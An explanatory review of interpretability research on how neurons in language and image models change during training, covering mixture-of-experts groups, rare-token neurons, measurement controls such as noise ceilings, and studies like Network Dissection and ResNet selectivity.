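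To find out what the neurons do, Zhang and colleagues prepared 576 small classification problems. Most involve deciding which of two meanings a word has in a sentence. Others involve deciding whether a factual statement is correct or doing a language task such as judging sentiment. A neuron's score on a problem reflects how well its strongest activation in each sentence separates the two answers, and a group's score is the average of its neurons' scores. For each problem, the researchers ranked all the neurons and all the groups, then checked how well the rankings at neighbouring checkpoints agreed.

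The rankings of groups reached a correlation of 0.9 after about 15% of training (30,000 steps), while the rankings of individual neurons became similarly stable only after about 75% (150,000 steps). The study also tested random groups, because averaging over many neurons reduces noise and could alone make groups seem more stable. The random groups stabilised more slowly than the real ones.

This control is helpful but inconclusive. Random groups tend to have almost equal averages because each contains a mix of neurons, so a small fluctuation is enough to change their ranking. The averages of groups of similar neurons differ more, so their ranking would be steadier even if individual neurons changed just as much.

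Each group keeps the same neurons throughout this experiment. The Switch Transformer's design determines which neurons belong to which expert, and Zhang and colleagues took T5's groups from the last checkpoint and applied them to all the earlier ones. The result therefore shows that the ranking of groups defined in advance or in hindsight soon becomes stable, but it doesn't show that neurons settle early into the groups they fire with. Testing that would require regrouping the neurons at every checkpoint and comparing which neurons end up together.

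The evidence that the groups matter to the finished model is stronger. In T5, Zhang and colleagues added random noise to the 10% of groups in the last four layers that scored highest on several language tasks, about 3% of the groups in the whole model. Average accuracy fell by nearly 30%, and the model did no better than guessing. Adding noise to the same number of individually top-scoring neurons did less damage once more than 6% of neurons were disturbed. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that neurons in a group work together, so a good neuron can't do much without the others in its group.

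A group can also keep the same members while what it does changes, and tracking membership alone would miss this. The study measured whether problems about similar words rely on the same experts in the Switch Transformer. In the lowest expert layer, the link between word similarity and shared experts formed quickly and remained. In three higher layers, it rose early in training and then declined to around zero, which the authors suggest may reflect a shift from individual words to more abstract meaning.

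A newer study also found that groups of neurons were more stable than individual neurons, but it complicates the idea that neurons settle during training. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* ranked neurons and experts by the size of their contribution to the layer's output. In two pretraining runs, the rankings at neighbouring checkpoints had median correlations of 0.990 and 0.916 for experts and 0.939 and 0.842 for neurons. Between the first and last checkpoints, the correlations for neurons fell to 0.337 and 0.450. Small changes between neighbouring checkpoints can therefore add up to a large change over the whole run. The same could be true of the neurons that Zhang and colleagues describe as stable, since their measure also compares neighbouring checkpoints. In both studies, ranks can also stay stable while responses change.

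### Neurons for rare words

A network could benefit from reserving some neurons for rare words. In *Emergent Specialization*, Jing Liu and two colleagues looked for such neurons by ablating each neuron in the last MLP layer and measuring how much the model's loss on rare tokens changed. In Pythia-410M, an open language model, about 1.7% of the neurons had far more influence on this loss than the rest. This group formed during training. Early on, influence declined smoothly from the most important neuron to the less important ones, and then the top group gradually separated from the rest.

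*Emergent Specialization* also reports that these neurons fire together and avoid firing with others. Its main text gives an average cosine similarity of about 0.41 within the group, compared with 0.03 for random neurons. But its appendix gives much smaller correlations for five finished models:

| Model | Neurons that promote rare tokens | Neurons that suppress them | Random neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
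| Pythia-70M | 0.028 | 0.045 | 0.011 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.036 | 0.052 | 0.007 |
| GPT-2 Small | 0.017 | 0.019 | 0.017 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.004 | 0.011 | 0.012 |
| GPT-2 XL | 0.036 | 0.016 | −0.007 |

The difference from random neurons is visible in the two Pythia models and GPT-2 XL but absent or negligible in the other two. Even the highest correlation, 0.052, means one neuron's activation accounts for less than 0.3% of the variation in another's. The neurons also don't seem to be negatively correlated with the rest of the layer, since their correlations with random neurons lie between −0.004 and 0.006. One possible reason for the gap between 0.41 and these correlations is that a high baseline raises cosine similarity, so two neurons that are always fairly active would look similar even if the changes in their activation were unrelated.

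A follow-up paper, *Distributed Specialization* (Liu, Wang and Li, 2025), measured coordination by counting the independent directions needed to capture 95% of the variation in a group's activations. If 100 neurons always rise and fall together, one direction is enough, whereas 100 unrelated neurons that vary equally need 95. Divided by the number of neurons, the count was 0.72 to 0.81 for rare-token neurons and 0.82 to 0.90 for random ones. The lower ratio for rare-token neurons indicates some coordination, but the count also falls if a few neurons vary much more than the others, so it is best read alongside the correlations.

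It is less clear whether these neurons form distinct groups. Liu and colleagues linked neurons by mutual information, which also captures nonlinear relationships, and found modularity of 0.27 to 0.39 for rare-token neurons, against 0.15 to 0.19 for random ones. They concluded that the neurons aren't clustered because only one of the five differences, in Pythia-2.8B, was statistically significant. But modularity was higher for the rare-token neurons in all five comparisons, which suggests that they are more clustered than Liu and colleagues concluded.

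*No Clustering, No Routing* found no such difference. Using signed correlations as links, it measured modularity in GPT-2 XL at 0.07 and 0.11 for two kinds of rare-token neurons and 0.09 for random ones. The other paper reported 0.27 for rare-token neurons and 0.18 for random ones in the same model. The two papers define both links and rare tokens differently, so the disagreement may come from either choice or both.

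Both papers call the neurons "spatially distributed", which can be misleading. The order of neurons in a layer is arbitrary, so the phrase means only that the network of correlations doesn't divide into clear groups.

All three papers measure co-activation only in finished models, which is their main limitation for studying how neurons change. *Emergent Specialization* follows the neurons' influence through training but not their correlations, and Liu notes that the later work doesn't establish how the neurons develop. The rare-token neurons may have begun to fire together as their influence grew, or they may have been weakly correlated from the start.

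Looking only at the last layer could also miss groups that span several layers. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) searched for such groups in Llama-3.1-8B, using ten million prompts. It linked neurons that repeatedly influenced the model's output on the same prompts, divided the network into groups, and tested the groups by intervening on new prompts. One group has six neurons, each in a different layer, that promote words beginning with a vowel after "an". Links based on influence reflect a neuron's role better than links based on activation, because two neurons can be active together without affecting the same prediction. Applying this method to successive checkpoints could show when such a group forms and whether its members are later replaced.

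### Which concepts share neurons

Wilam's study of OpenCoder tracks through training whether two Python constructs have the same carriers. This is related to co-activation, which measures whether two neurons respond to the same inputs. In a table with a row for each construct and a column for each neuron, carrier sharing compares rows, whereas co-activation compares columns.

The study covers 169 constructs, which make 14,196 pairs. Two constructs share a median of 13% of their carriers, compared with the 5% expected by chance. Over the recorded part of training, sharing fell by more than the measurement noise for 11,402 pairs (about 80%) and rose by more than the noise for 1,868 (about 13%). The median fall was 3.4 percentage points, eight times the noise. The constructs' carrier sets therefore slowly became more distinct. Wilam could not determine when a given pair began to separate, and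 the size of the separation was unrelated to how much the model improved on the rarer construct.

It is tempting to conclude that individual neurons became more selective, but the size of the carrier sets complicates this. Each set always contains 7,373 neurons, so the total number of memberships can't fall. If neuron *n* belongs to *k*ₙ sets, it is a shared carrier for *k*ₙ(*k*ₙ − 1)/2 pairs of constructs, and so

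$$\sum_{\text{pairs}} \text{shared carriers} = \sum_n \frac{k_n(k_n-1)}{2}$$

If one neuron belongs to ten sets and another belongs to none, together they contribute 45 shared pairs of sets. If each belongs to five, they contribute only 20. With the same total number of memberships, average sharing can therefore fall only if memberships become more evenly spread over the neurons. Wilam's other figures fit this, since the share of neurons in no carrier set fell from 23% to 11%. Some neurons may have narrowed their responses while others gained new ones, but the pairwise figures can't show which neurons changed in which way.

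Different tokens with the same role came to share more carriers during training. OpenCoder represents an indented `for` and a `for` at the start of a line as separate tokens. Between the first checkpoint and the end of training, the overlap between their carrier sets rose from 44% to 59% of the highest overlap that measurement noise allows. The overlap also rose for the other eleven constructs that have two such tokens. A neuron that begins to respond to both forms of `for` has broadened across tokens, even if it responds to fewer constructs than before.

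Something similar may happen between languages. *Cross-Lingual Generalization and Compression* (2025) followed the multilingual model BLOOM-560M from training step 1,000 to step 400,000 and compared the 500 neurons most closely associated with each concept in different languages. It describes a shift from language-specific to shared neurons, with part of the similarity between languages due to a common script. This is compatible with the separation in OpenCoder, because words for the same concept in two languages, like the two forms of `for`, differ in form but share a meaning, whereas most pairs of Python constructs also differ in meaning.

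## What can look like a change of function without being one?

If a researcher measures a neuron twice at the same checkpoint, using different prompts of the same kind, the two response profiles will differ slightly. The weights are the same, so the difference comes entirely from the prompts. Any comparison between checkpoints also contains this noise. Other false signals can come from a narrow set of stimuli, the cut-off for "top" neurons, an overall change in activation scale, or uneven gaps between checkpoints.

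### Noise and the noise ceiling

Each number in a response profile is an average over a limited number of inputs. If a neuron's activation has a standard deviation of 1 across dog pictures, its average over 25 pictures has a typical error of 0.2, and with 100 pictures the error is still 0.1. *Five key factors determining pairwise correlations in visual cortex*, a study of brain recordings, explains that noise in such averages can bias later calculations when there are few trials.

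Noise lowers the correlation between two profiles. Pospisil and Bair point out in *The unbiased estimation of the fraction of variance explained by a model* (2021) that a model that perfectly explains a brain cell's responses can appear to perform poorly because the recordings are noisy. For the same reason, an artificial neuron that hasn't changed can have clearly different profiles at two checkpoints.

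To correct for this, researchers first need each profile's reliability, the correlation between two independent measurements of the same checkpoint. They then divide the correlation between checkpoints by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities:

$$r_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{r_{\text{observed}}}{\sqrt{\rho_1\,\rho_2}}$$

Suppose the observed correlation is 0.60 and the reliabilities are 0.80 and 0.70. The square root of the product of the reliabilities is √0.56, or about 0.75. This is the noise ceiling, the correlation we would expect if the neuron hadn't changed. The corrected correlation is 0.60 / 0.75 = 0.80, so the neuron probably changed, but less than the raw figure suggests. The correction doesn't show what kind of change occurred.

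We take the square root of each checkpoint's reliability because each checkpoint contributes only one noisy profile. *Deep Neural Networks Explain Spiking Activity in Auditory Cortex* explains the square root for brain recordings. A correlation between two recordings contains two sources of noise, but a correlation between a recording and a noise-free model contains only one, so the researchers divide the correlation with the model by the square root of the reliability. With two checkpoints, both profiles are noisy, so we divide their correlation by the square root of each profile's reliability.

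*Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores* (2026) describes two common ways to estimate a noise ceiling. The split-half method randomly divides the measurements into halves, correlates the averages of the two halves and repeats this for many random splits. Each half has fewer measurements and is therefore noisier than the full set. The Spearman–Brown formula, which *The Illusion of Robustness* (2026) also uses in a study of language models, adjusts for this:

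$$\rho = \frac{2r}{1+r}$$

If the halves correlate at 0.67, for example, the full profile has a reliability of about 0.80. The other method estimates the noise from the variation between repeated measurements and subtracts it from the total variance of the averages. Brain cells vary in their response to the same stimulus, but a trained network normally gives the same activation for the same input, so repeated measurements of artificial neurons have to use different inputs of the same kind, such as different pictures of dogs.

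The correction assumes that the noise at the two checkpoints is independent, but it often isn't, because researchers use the same inputs at both. If many of the dog pictures happen to show grass, a neuron that responds to grass will seem to respond to dogs at both checkpoints. *Accounting for Biases in the Estimation of Neuronal Signal Correlation* (2021) describes the equivalent problem in the brain, where variability shared by two neurons can raise the correlation between them. Researchers can avoid this problem by using one set of pictures at the early checkpoint and a second, independent set at the late one. The reliability of each profile is then the correlation between the two sets at that checkpoint, so the Spearman–Brown formula isn't needed.

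The corrected correlation is imprecise when reliability is low. If both reliabilities are 0.2, the correction multiplies any error in the observed correlation by five, and the corrected value can exceed 1.

Noise also affects measured selectivity, but in the opposite direction, because part of a neuron's high average on its preferred stimulus may be luck. Suppose a neuron's true response is 1 for each of ten classes, and each average has a typical error of 0.2. The highest of the ten averages will be about 1.31 and the others will average about 0.97, which gives a selectivity index of 0.15 for a neuron with no selectivity. If its responses became less noisy during training, it would seem to become less selective. Choosing the preferred stimulus with one set of inputs and calculating selectivity with another removes this bias.

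### Running the same battery twice

Wilam built repeated measurement into the OpenCoder study. Each Python construct has eight "cores", or basic forms, such as a loop over a range of numbers or a loop that exits early. Combining these with many generated surroundings gives 720 prompts with the construct and 720 control prompts. The prompts for all constructs form a battery. Wilam drew the battery twice, with the same cores but different surroundings, and calls the two versions twins.

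In the trained model, the carrier sets from the two twins overlap by about 0.84, so about 16% of the carriers would seem to have left the set even if training had stopped. Only turnover beyond that is evidence of change. In an untrained model with random weights, the overlap is 0.28. Two random sets of this size would overlap by only 0.05, so the prompts and the model's design produce some agreement before the model has learned anything.

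*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that researchers should routinely compare their results with those from a randomised network. Its title refers to a 2009 experiment in which standard methods found "emotional" responses in the brain scan of a dead salmon, because the researchers had deliberately not corrected for the number of comparisons. The paper reproduces the effect with a randomly initialised BERT model, which had learned nothing. Across 300 sentences from film reviews, some components of the model's activations were significantly correlated with whether the review was positive. Searching for neurons that have changed carries the same risk. If a researcher tested all 147,456 neurons in OpenCoder at the usual 5% significance level, about 7,373 would seem to have changed even if none had.

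The twins share the same eight cores, so their disagreement measures noise from the surroundings but not from the choice of cores. When Wilam resampled the cores as well, the average overlap at the first checkpoint fell from 0.84 to 0.74. Part of this fall may come from the resampling itself, since a resample usually contains some cores twice and omits others. Wilam also reports that using the twins alone to correct agreement gave values above 1 for about 150 of 188 constructs, and therefore uses the resampled cores to calculate uncertainty.

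### Cut-offs for "top" neurons

The twins' whole concept profiles are much more similar than their lists of carriers. The profiles have a median cosine similarity of 0.986, yet 16% of the carriers differ. Many neurons lie close to the 5% cut-off, so a small difference in activation can add them to the list or remove them.

This also affects comparisons between checkpoints. Wilam found that about a third of the neurons that had left a carrier set were still in the top 10% for the same construct. Between checkpoints 1,000 steps apart, half of them were. Someone who looked only at the carrier sets would conclude that these neurons had lost a function they may have mostly kept.

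However, most of the departures were more than noise. In 92.5% of them, the neuron's response fell by more than the difference between its twin measurements. This test is rough for any single neuron, because its two measurements may be close by chance, making even a small fall seem large.

A better check is to repeat the analysis with other cut-offs. Wilam used six, which gave carrier sets of between 744 and 14,424 neurons. For each cut-off, the study compared the first checkpoint with checkpoints 20,000 to 30,000 steps later and found between 92.5% and 96.4% of the largest possible change, so the finding that the sets changed doesn't depend on the choice of 5%. Comparing whole profiles by cosine similarity led to the same conclusion.

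### When the stimuli create the pattern

The choice of stimuli can suggest a preference that the neuron doesn't have. Bolukbasi and colleagues showed annotators the sentences that most strongly activated a neuron, as well as random sets of ten sentences. Both annotators found a pattern in 14% of the random sets, probably because each dataset covers a narrow range of topics. If a researcher labels a neuron separately at two checkpoints, some changes of label may come from such accidental patterns.

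Rare concepts are especially hard to identify. In *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025) calculated how many inputs are needed to match a neuron to a concept with a given accuracy. One common score, AUROC, measures how often the neuron is more active on an input with the concept than on one without it. By their formula for this score, a concept that appears in 0.1% of inputs requires about 48 times as many inputs as one that appears in 5%. They also test how stable a label is by repeatedly resampling the inputs and identifying the concept again. If a neuron's label changes from "dog" to "wolf" under resampling at a single checkpoint, the same change between two checkpoints is weak evidence of retuning.

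Even carefully designed prompts can mislead. When a neuron left the carrier set of one construct, Wilam checked which other constructs it had begun to respond to more strongly. In three pairs of early checkpoints, constructs that shared a token with the old one showed such an increase 1.4 to 1.8 times as often as expected by chance. This made it look as if neurons were moving to related constructs.

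The wording of the prompts is another possible explanation. Many of the `for` loops contained the word `range`, but the control prompts did not, so subtracting the controls couldn't remove the response to `range`. A neuron that responded only to `range` could count as a carrier of `for`. When Wilam excluded the pairs of constructs where this could happen, the ratio fell to between 0.65 and 0.86, below the level expected by chance.

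A change in the mixture of prompts can also look like a change of function. Wilam gave some kinds of surrounding code more weight and others less, without changing the model or the constructs. This moved the concept profiles a median of 2.3 times as far as they moved between the twins. A researcher who changed the mixture between checkpoints could easily mistake this shift for an effect of training.

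### A change of scale

Wilam reports and corrects four measurement errors from the OpenCoder study. In one, the program measured the size of responses with standardised activations, which it had divided by each neuron's usual spread, instead of raw activations as planned.

That spread shrank during training. Suppose a neuron's response to `for` falls from 2 to 1.5 while its usual spread falls from 1 to 0.5. Its raw response has become weaker, but its standardised response has risen from 2 to 3. For the `for` loop, the combined size of the response across all neurons changed as follows:

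| Training tokens | Raw size | Standardised size |
|---|---|---|
| 4.19 billion | 184.5 | 239.6 |
| 83.9 billion | 143.0 | 270.9 |
| 2.03 trillion | 96.0 | 251.5 |

The raw size fell by almost half, while the standardised size ended slightly higher than it began. Most constructs showed the same pattern, with the raw size falling for 148 of 169 and the standardised size rising for 144.

The error also exaggerated the effect of a construct's frequency. With standardised activations, a construct ten times as common seemed to reach a stable response size after about half as many tokens (a factor of 1.9), but with raw activations the factor was only 1.2.

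If a neuron's standardised response to a construct grows but its raw response does not, the neuron is not responding to the construct more strongly. It may have become less active on everything else.

### Unequal gaps between checkpoints

The other three errors came from the spacing of the checkpoints. Wilam had planned to compare each carrier set with the set at a later checkpoint that had 1.25 to 2 times as many training tokens. A set would count as settled once at least 70% of its members were still in it at the later checkpoint, provided the share stayed above 70% until the end of training.

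A set keeps more of its members over a short gap between checkpoints than over a long one. The median share kept was 73% for the closest checkpoints and 61% for the furthest. For one construct, the share kept from a single checkpoint was 72% when the later checkpoint had 1.25 times as many tokens and 61% when it had 1.56 times as many. Near the end of training, the only later checkpoints are close by. Twelve constructs seemed to settle at the same checkpoint, after 1.527 trillion tokens, but they passed the threshold only because the gaps became shorter. There were no later results to show whether they stayed above it.

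A similar error affected the annealing branch, a separate continuation of training in which the learning rate gradually falls. The branch uses only about 6% as many tokens as the training before it, so its checkpoints are close together. Nearly every carrier set kept more than 70% of its members from the start, and all 169 constructs seemed to settle at the branch's first checkpoint.

The remaining error concerned the speed of change. To compare gaps of different lengths, an early draft divided turnover by the number of steps and concluded that the speed was roughly constant. This assumes that turnover grows in proportion to the number of steps, which can't be true for long because a set can't lose more than all its members. Wilam then fitted a curve that accounted for the gap, but it assumed no turnover at a gap of zero, although two measurements of the same checkpoint already differ by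 16%. The final version, which compares only pairs of checkpoints with similar gaps and subtracts the turnover between the twins, shows that the change keeps slowing.

The corrected, much stricter rule for settling requires at least one checkpoint below the threshold before the crossing and at least two after it, and the result must be the same for two ways of choosing the later checkpoint. None of the 169 carrier sets settled under this rule.

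### Would the method have found a change?

A rule could be so strict that it would never find that anything had settled. To check whether this explained the result, Wilam inserted artificial settlings into the measured turnover curves and tested whether the corrected rule could find them. Some were abrupt and others gradual, and they occurred at five points between 84 billion and 1.5 trillion tokens. Wilam also added noise from the curves of other constructs and repeated each test 338 times.

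The rule found more than 99% of the abrupt settlings inserted at every point, and more than 99% of the gradual ones inserted up to 500 billion tokens. It found none of the gradual ones inserted at 1 or 1.5 trillion, because they were still under way when the record ended. The result is therefore good evidence against an abrupt settling between 84 billion and 1.5 trillion tokens, or a gradual one before about 500 billion. It doesn't rule out that some carrier sets were gradually settling late in training.

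The rule found no settlings in 338 curves without an artificial one, but this is less informative because Wilam had corrected the rule after seeing false settlings in the same data. The rule might still find false settlings with another model.

The same kind of test works for a single neuron. A researcher could take a neuron's measured profile, shift half of its response to dogs over to cars, add realistic noise and run the whole analysis. If the analysis detected only a fifth of such changes, a failure to find retuning in the real data would be weak evidence that no retuning occurred.

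### From activations to a verdict

The following steps combine these controls with the measures of selectivity and similarity. They test only what a neuron responds to, so they can't detect a change in its role.

1. Choose the stimuli in advance and collect two independent sets of inputs for them. Use the same two sets at every checkpoint, and include control inputs that look similar but lack the concept.

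2. Choose pairs of checkpoints with similar numbers of steps between them. Include an untrained copy of the network to see which responses appear without learning.

3. Record the neuron's average raw activation for every stimulus, separately for each set of inputs. If standardised values are also necessary, keep both versions.

4. At each checkpoint, correlate the profiles from the two sets to find their reliability. If either reliability is close to zero, the verdict is undecided.

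5. Correlate the early profile from one set with the late profile from the other, and apply the noise correction. Resample the inputs to see how uncertain the result is.

6. Find the preferred stimulus at each checkpoint with one set and confirm it with the other. If it has changed by more than the noise, the verdict is retuning. Note whether the response to the old stimulus has fallen. If the top two stimuli are too close to separate, the verdict is undecided.

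7. If the preferred stimulus is the same, compare selectivity. A rise beyond the noise means sharpening. A fall means broadening if the neuron has also begun to respond to particular new stimuli. If all responses have changed by the same factor or the same amount, only the neuron's strength or baseline has changed, and neither verdict applies.

8. Repeat the analysis with a different set of stimuli and check whether the change is still there at the next two checkpoints. If the results conflict, or there are no later checkpoints to examine, the verdict is undecided.

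9. When studying many neurons, apply the same steps to two measurements of a single checkpoint. Any neurons that seem to have changed are false alarms, and their number shows how many to expect in the real comparison.

10. If no change is visible, insert artificial changes of a size that would matter and count how many the analysis finds. Call the neuron unchanged only if it finds nearly all of them. Otherwise, the verdict is undecided.

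## What happens to neurons in image models during training and retraining?

The first studies to follow neurons in image networks used few of these controls, so they are better evidence of which kinds of change occur than of how often they occur. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, trained an eight-layer network on ImageNet, a collection of 1.3 million pictures in 1,000 classes. They chose random neurons from each layer and, at eight points between epoch 1 and epoch 64, found the training picture that activated each neuron most strongly. To see which part of the picture caused the response, they set all other activations in the layer to zero and ran the network's operations in reverse, back to the pixels.

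The images for the lower layers settled within a few epochs, while those for the upper layers took 40 to 50. Some images changed abruptly from one checkpoint to the next. Zeiler and Fergus explain that a different picture had begun to activate the neuron most strongly. A tiny change can cause this if two pictures activate the neuron almost equally. The reverse projection also reproduces details of the particular picture, so two pictures of the same kind of object can produce images that look quite different.

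Five years later, *DeepTracker* (2018), which presents a tool for inspecting training, still identified only a few studies that visualised training. These studies typically compared several snapshots, much as Zeiler and Fergus had done.

### Matching neurons to concepts

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, replaced inspection by eye with a score. They collected pictures labelled with 1,197 concepts, including colours, textures, materials, parts, objects and scenes. Most of the labels mark the exact pixels that show the concept, so researchers can check whether a neuron is active where a dog appears, not just whether it is active on pictures with dogs.

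The method first records the neuron's activation at every position in every picture and finds the level that only 0.5% of these activations exceed. It then enlarges each map of activations to the size of the picture and marks the region above that level. Finally, it compares the marked regions with the labelled ones:

$$\mathrm{IoU}_{k,c} = \frac{\sum |M_k \cap L_c|}{\sum |M_k \cup L_c|}$$

Here *M*ₖ is the region that neuron *k* marks in a picture, *L*_c is the region labelled with concept *c*, and the sums run over the pictures. The score, called intersection over union (IoU), is the number of pixels in both regions divided by the number in at least one. If a neuron marks 10,000 pixels in total, dogs cover 20,000, and 3,000 pixels are in both, the score for "dog" is 3,000 / 27,000, or about 0.11. The neuron's label is the concept with the highest score, if that score exceeds 0.04.

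This is a low bar, since two regions of equal size pass it if they share about 8% of their pixels. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) criticises the threshold as surprisingly low and unexplained, and points out that only a small fraction of neurons pass it even in the network with the most detectors. However, high scores are impossible for some concepts. A neuron marks only about 0.5% of all positions, so its score for a concept that covers 10% of the pixels can't be much above 0.05, even if every marked pixel shows that concept. Bau and colleagues report that other thresholds change the number of detectors but not which networks have more of them.

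The labels are also sometimes wrong, which is a better reason for caution. Bau and colleagues asked raters whether each label described most of the picture regions that strongly activated a neuron. In the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels and 91% of the labels written by people. In the first layer, they accepted 37% of the automatic labels and 82% of those written by people.

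The label also depends on the 0.5% cut-off. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017), a longer version of the study, describes one neuron that detects paintings and another that detects horses. With a looser cut-off, the best label for both is the colour brown. A neuron whose label changed from horses to paintings during training might therefore have responded to brown things all along.

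Even so, there is good evidence that single neurons are worth labelling. Bau and colleagues replaced the 256 neurons in AlexNet's last convolutional layer with 256 random mixtures of them, which together contain the same information. The mixtures matched 80% fewer distinct concepts than the neurons did.

### New detectors during ordinary training

Bau and colleagues applied the method to checkpoints of an AlexNet learning to recognise 205 kinds of scene, such as kitchens and coasts. Detectors for objects and their parts began to appear in the last convolutional layer after about 10,000 training steps. At 256 pictures per step, that is little more than one pass through the 2.4 million training pictures. Bau and colleagues found no sign that neurons in this layer first detected textures or materials and later became object detectors.

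Zhou and colleagues followed six of these neurons more closely. One already detected snowy mountains at step 2,446, about a quarter of the way through the first pass. Two others detected roads at first, but during training one came to detect cars and the other airplanes. If a road counts as an object, these changes fit the earlier finding, which was about moves between broad categories such as texture and object.

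The change from roads to cars could be retuning, or the neuron may only have become more precise. Cars usually stand on roads, so a neuron that was active on cars and the ground around them might at first overlap more with the labelled road than with the labelled car. If its active region then shrank to the car, its label would change. Telling these cases apart would require the neuron's scores for both concepts at each checkpoint and its responses to empty roads. The ConceptEvo neuron that moved from the eyes of furry animals to human necks is a clearer example of a switch during ordinary training.

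Some neurons may have preferences before training begins. *Face detection in untrained deep neural networks* reports that networks with random weights contain neurons selective for faces, and for 39 of the 1,000 ImageNet classes. The neurons for one of these classes, a flower called gazania, responded more strongly to the whole flower than to scrambled versions of it. But *Category selectivity observed in the human brain is distinct from category selectivity* reports neurons selective for faces, bodies and scenes in trained networks and none in untrained ones. Its test is strict, because a neuron must respond more to its preferred category than to every other category by a wide statistical margin, and the preference must hold on a second set of pictures. The disagreement may therefore be partly about how strong a preference has to be to count. If weak preferences exist from the start, some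 neurons that seem to become detectors during training may be strengthening a preference they already had.

Batch normalization, the rescaling step that Morcos and colleagues found made neurons less selective, also greatly reduced the number of concept detectors. Bau and colleagues suspect that the rescaling makes it easy for a network to rotate its representation during training, which would spread concepts from single neurons across combinations of neurons. If so, neurons could change their responses while the layer kept the same information. This is a conjecture, because they compared only fully trained networks.

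### A burst of selectivity in the first epoch

Ranadive and colleagues studied ordinary training in more detail. They trained ten copies of ResNet-50, a 50-layer image network, on ImageNet for 90 epochs, starting each copy from different random weights. They tracked the average class selectivity index of the neurons in each of the network's four successive modules.

Selectivity rose sharply in all four modules during the first epoch. In networks saved ten times per epoch, the rise was visible after 2,000 batches of 128 pictures, about a fifth of the training set. In the first three modules, selectivity then fell quickly over three to five epochs and slowly leveled off, at about 0.2 to 0.3 in the first two and 0.4 in the third. In the last module it stayed at about 0.7.

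Ranadive and colleagues suggest that the early burst is a crude shortcut. When they compared how the modules represent the same pictures, the representations in the first module and the last layers were very similar in the first epochs but not later. The network is close to linear at that stage, so they propose that all layers learn to separate the classes together, with later layers passing on what earlier ones have learned. The similarity and the selectivity rise and fall at about the same time, but this alone doesn't show that one causes the other.

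To test whether the network used its selective neurons, the researchers ablated more and more neurons in one module at a time, starting with the most selective. They did this at several epochs and compared the results with ablation in random order. In the first and third modules, removing selective neurons did more damage early in training than later. This pattern was less clear in the second module. Random ablation did about the same damage throughout training.

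The selective neurons in these modules mattered less than the average neuron, though. At every epoch, removing neurons in random order did more damage than removing the most selective ones first. This was true even in the early epochs, when the selective neurons mattered more than they did later. The last module was the only one where removing the most selective neurons first did more damage, and it did so throughout training.

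The third experiment changed the training itself. Ranadive and colleagues added a term for selectivity to the loss:

$$\text{loss} = \text{classification loss} - \alpha\,\mu_{SI}$$

where μ_SI is the average selectivity index. With a negative α, selectivity increases the loss, so training pushes it down. They set α to −20 for the first three modules and varied when the penalty applied.

| When the penalty applied | Accuracy compared with normal training |
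|---|---|
| From the start, for 60 epochs | Lower, with no full recovery |
| For the first four epochs only | Lower at first, recovered by epoch 20 |
| From epoch 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5 onward | About the same |

The timing matters, since a strong penalty did almost no harm if it began after the first epoch. Ranadive and colleagues conclude that early selectivity is essential for successful training. But the networks in the second row had no early burst and still caught up, which suggests that early selectivity is helpful but not essential.

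It is also uncertain whether the missing selectivity caused the damage. Using a positive α to *raise* selectivity in the first epochs also reduced accuracy, so the first epoch may be a bad time to interfere with a network. In two smaller networks, ResNet-18 and ResNet-34, selectivity rose early only in the last two modules, yet penalizing it from the start harmed them too. Testing an equally strong penalty on a property unrelated to selectivity would help separate these explanations.

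### Which neurons became less selective?

The average index can't show which neurons caused the fall. If a module's average drops from 0.5 to 0.3, every neuron may have lost 0.2, or two-fifths of the neurons may have lost all their selectivity while the rest kept theirs. The neurons that lost it may have started responding to many classes, or they may have stopped activating, since the formula also gives a dead neuron an index of 0.

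Ranadive and colleagues call the selective neurons in a finished network a vestige of the early phase. This reasonably describes the layer's average selectivity, but it applies to individual neurons only if those selective at epoch 90 were already selective in the first epoch, with the same preferred class. The study doesn't report whether they were, and the ablations don't show it, since the most selective neurons may differ between epochs. One could test this by recording the preferred class of the most selective tenth of neurons after the first epoch, then checking their selectivity and preferred class again at the end of training.

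Following individual neurons might also explain an apparent conflict with Zeiler and Fergus. The last module of ResNet-50 is highly selective after one epoch and remains so, whereas the upper layers of their older network took 40 to 50 epochs to develop. The networks differ in many ways, which may be enough to explain the conflict. But both results would also make sense if neurons in the upper layers became selective early and then kept changing what they were selective for.

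### Retraining for a different task

Zhou and colleagues also studied retraining. They continued training an AlexNet on scenes after it had learned to recognise the objects in ImageNet, and did the reverse with a network that had started with scenes. They compared the labels of the 256 neurons in the last convolutional layer before and after retraining.

Slightly more than half of the neurons kept their concept, 139 in the network that moved from objects to scenes and 135 in the one that moved from scenes to objects. The changes suited the new task. In the network that moved to scenes, a dog detector became a horse detector and another became a cow detector, both useful for recognising pastures and corrals. In the network that moved to objects, several neurons became dog detectors, because ImageNet has many classes of dog.

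One of the changes looks arbitrary at first. A neuron that had detected white dogs ended up detecting waterfalls. In between, its label was "white" and then "crystalline", which suggests that it had responded to white, textured surfaces from the beginning. Its label changed completely, but its responses may have changed much less. Zhou and colleagues sorted all 117 neurons that changed in this network by what the old and new concepts had in common:

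| What the old and new concepts share | Neurons |
|---|---|
| Similar shape | 47 |
| Similar texture | 31 |
| Similar colour | 18 |
| Similar type of object | 13 |
| No clear similarity | 8 |

By this count, 93% of the changes were between concepts with something in common. This fits the idea that retraining adapts what a neuron already detects instead of building a new detector. But with four kinds of similarity, many randomly chosen pairs of concepts would also have something in common, and the study doesn't report how many. If 80% of random pairs also shared a shape, texture, colour or type, for example, the 93% would be much weaker evidence. Only 13 of the 117 neurons moved to a similar type of object. Most of the similarities were visual, so related meanings would have been a poor guide to what these neurons detected next.

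### Learning to read

The human brain has a region that responds more to written words than to other images, and it forms when a person learns to read. One hypothesis is that reading takes over neurons that used to recognise faces and objects. Another is that the region's location depends on existing connections to areas for spoken language. In *Emergence of a compositional neural code for written words*, Hannagan, Agrawal and colleagues (2021) used an image network to examine both hypotheses.

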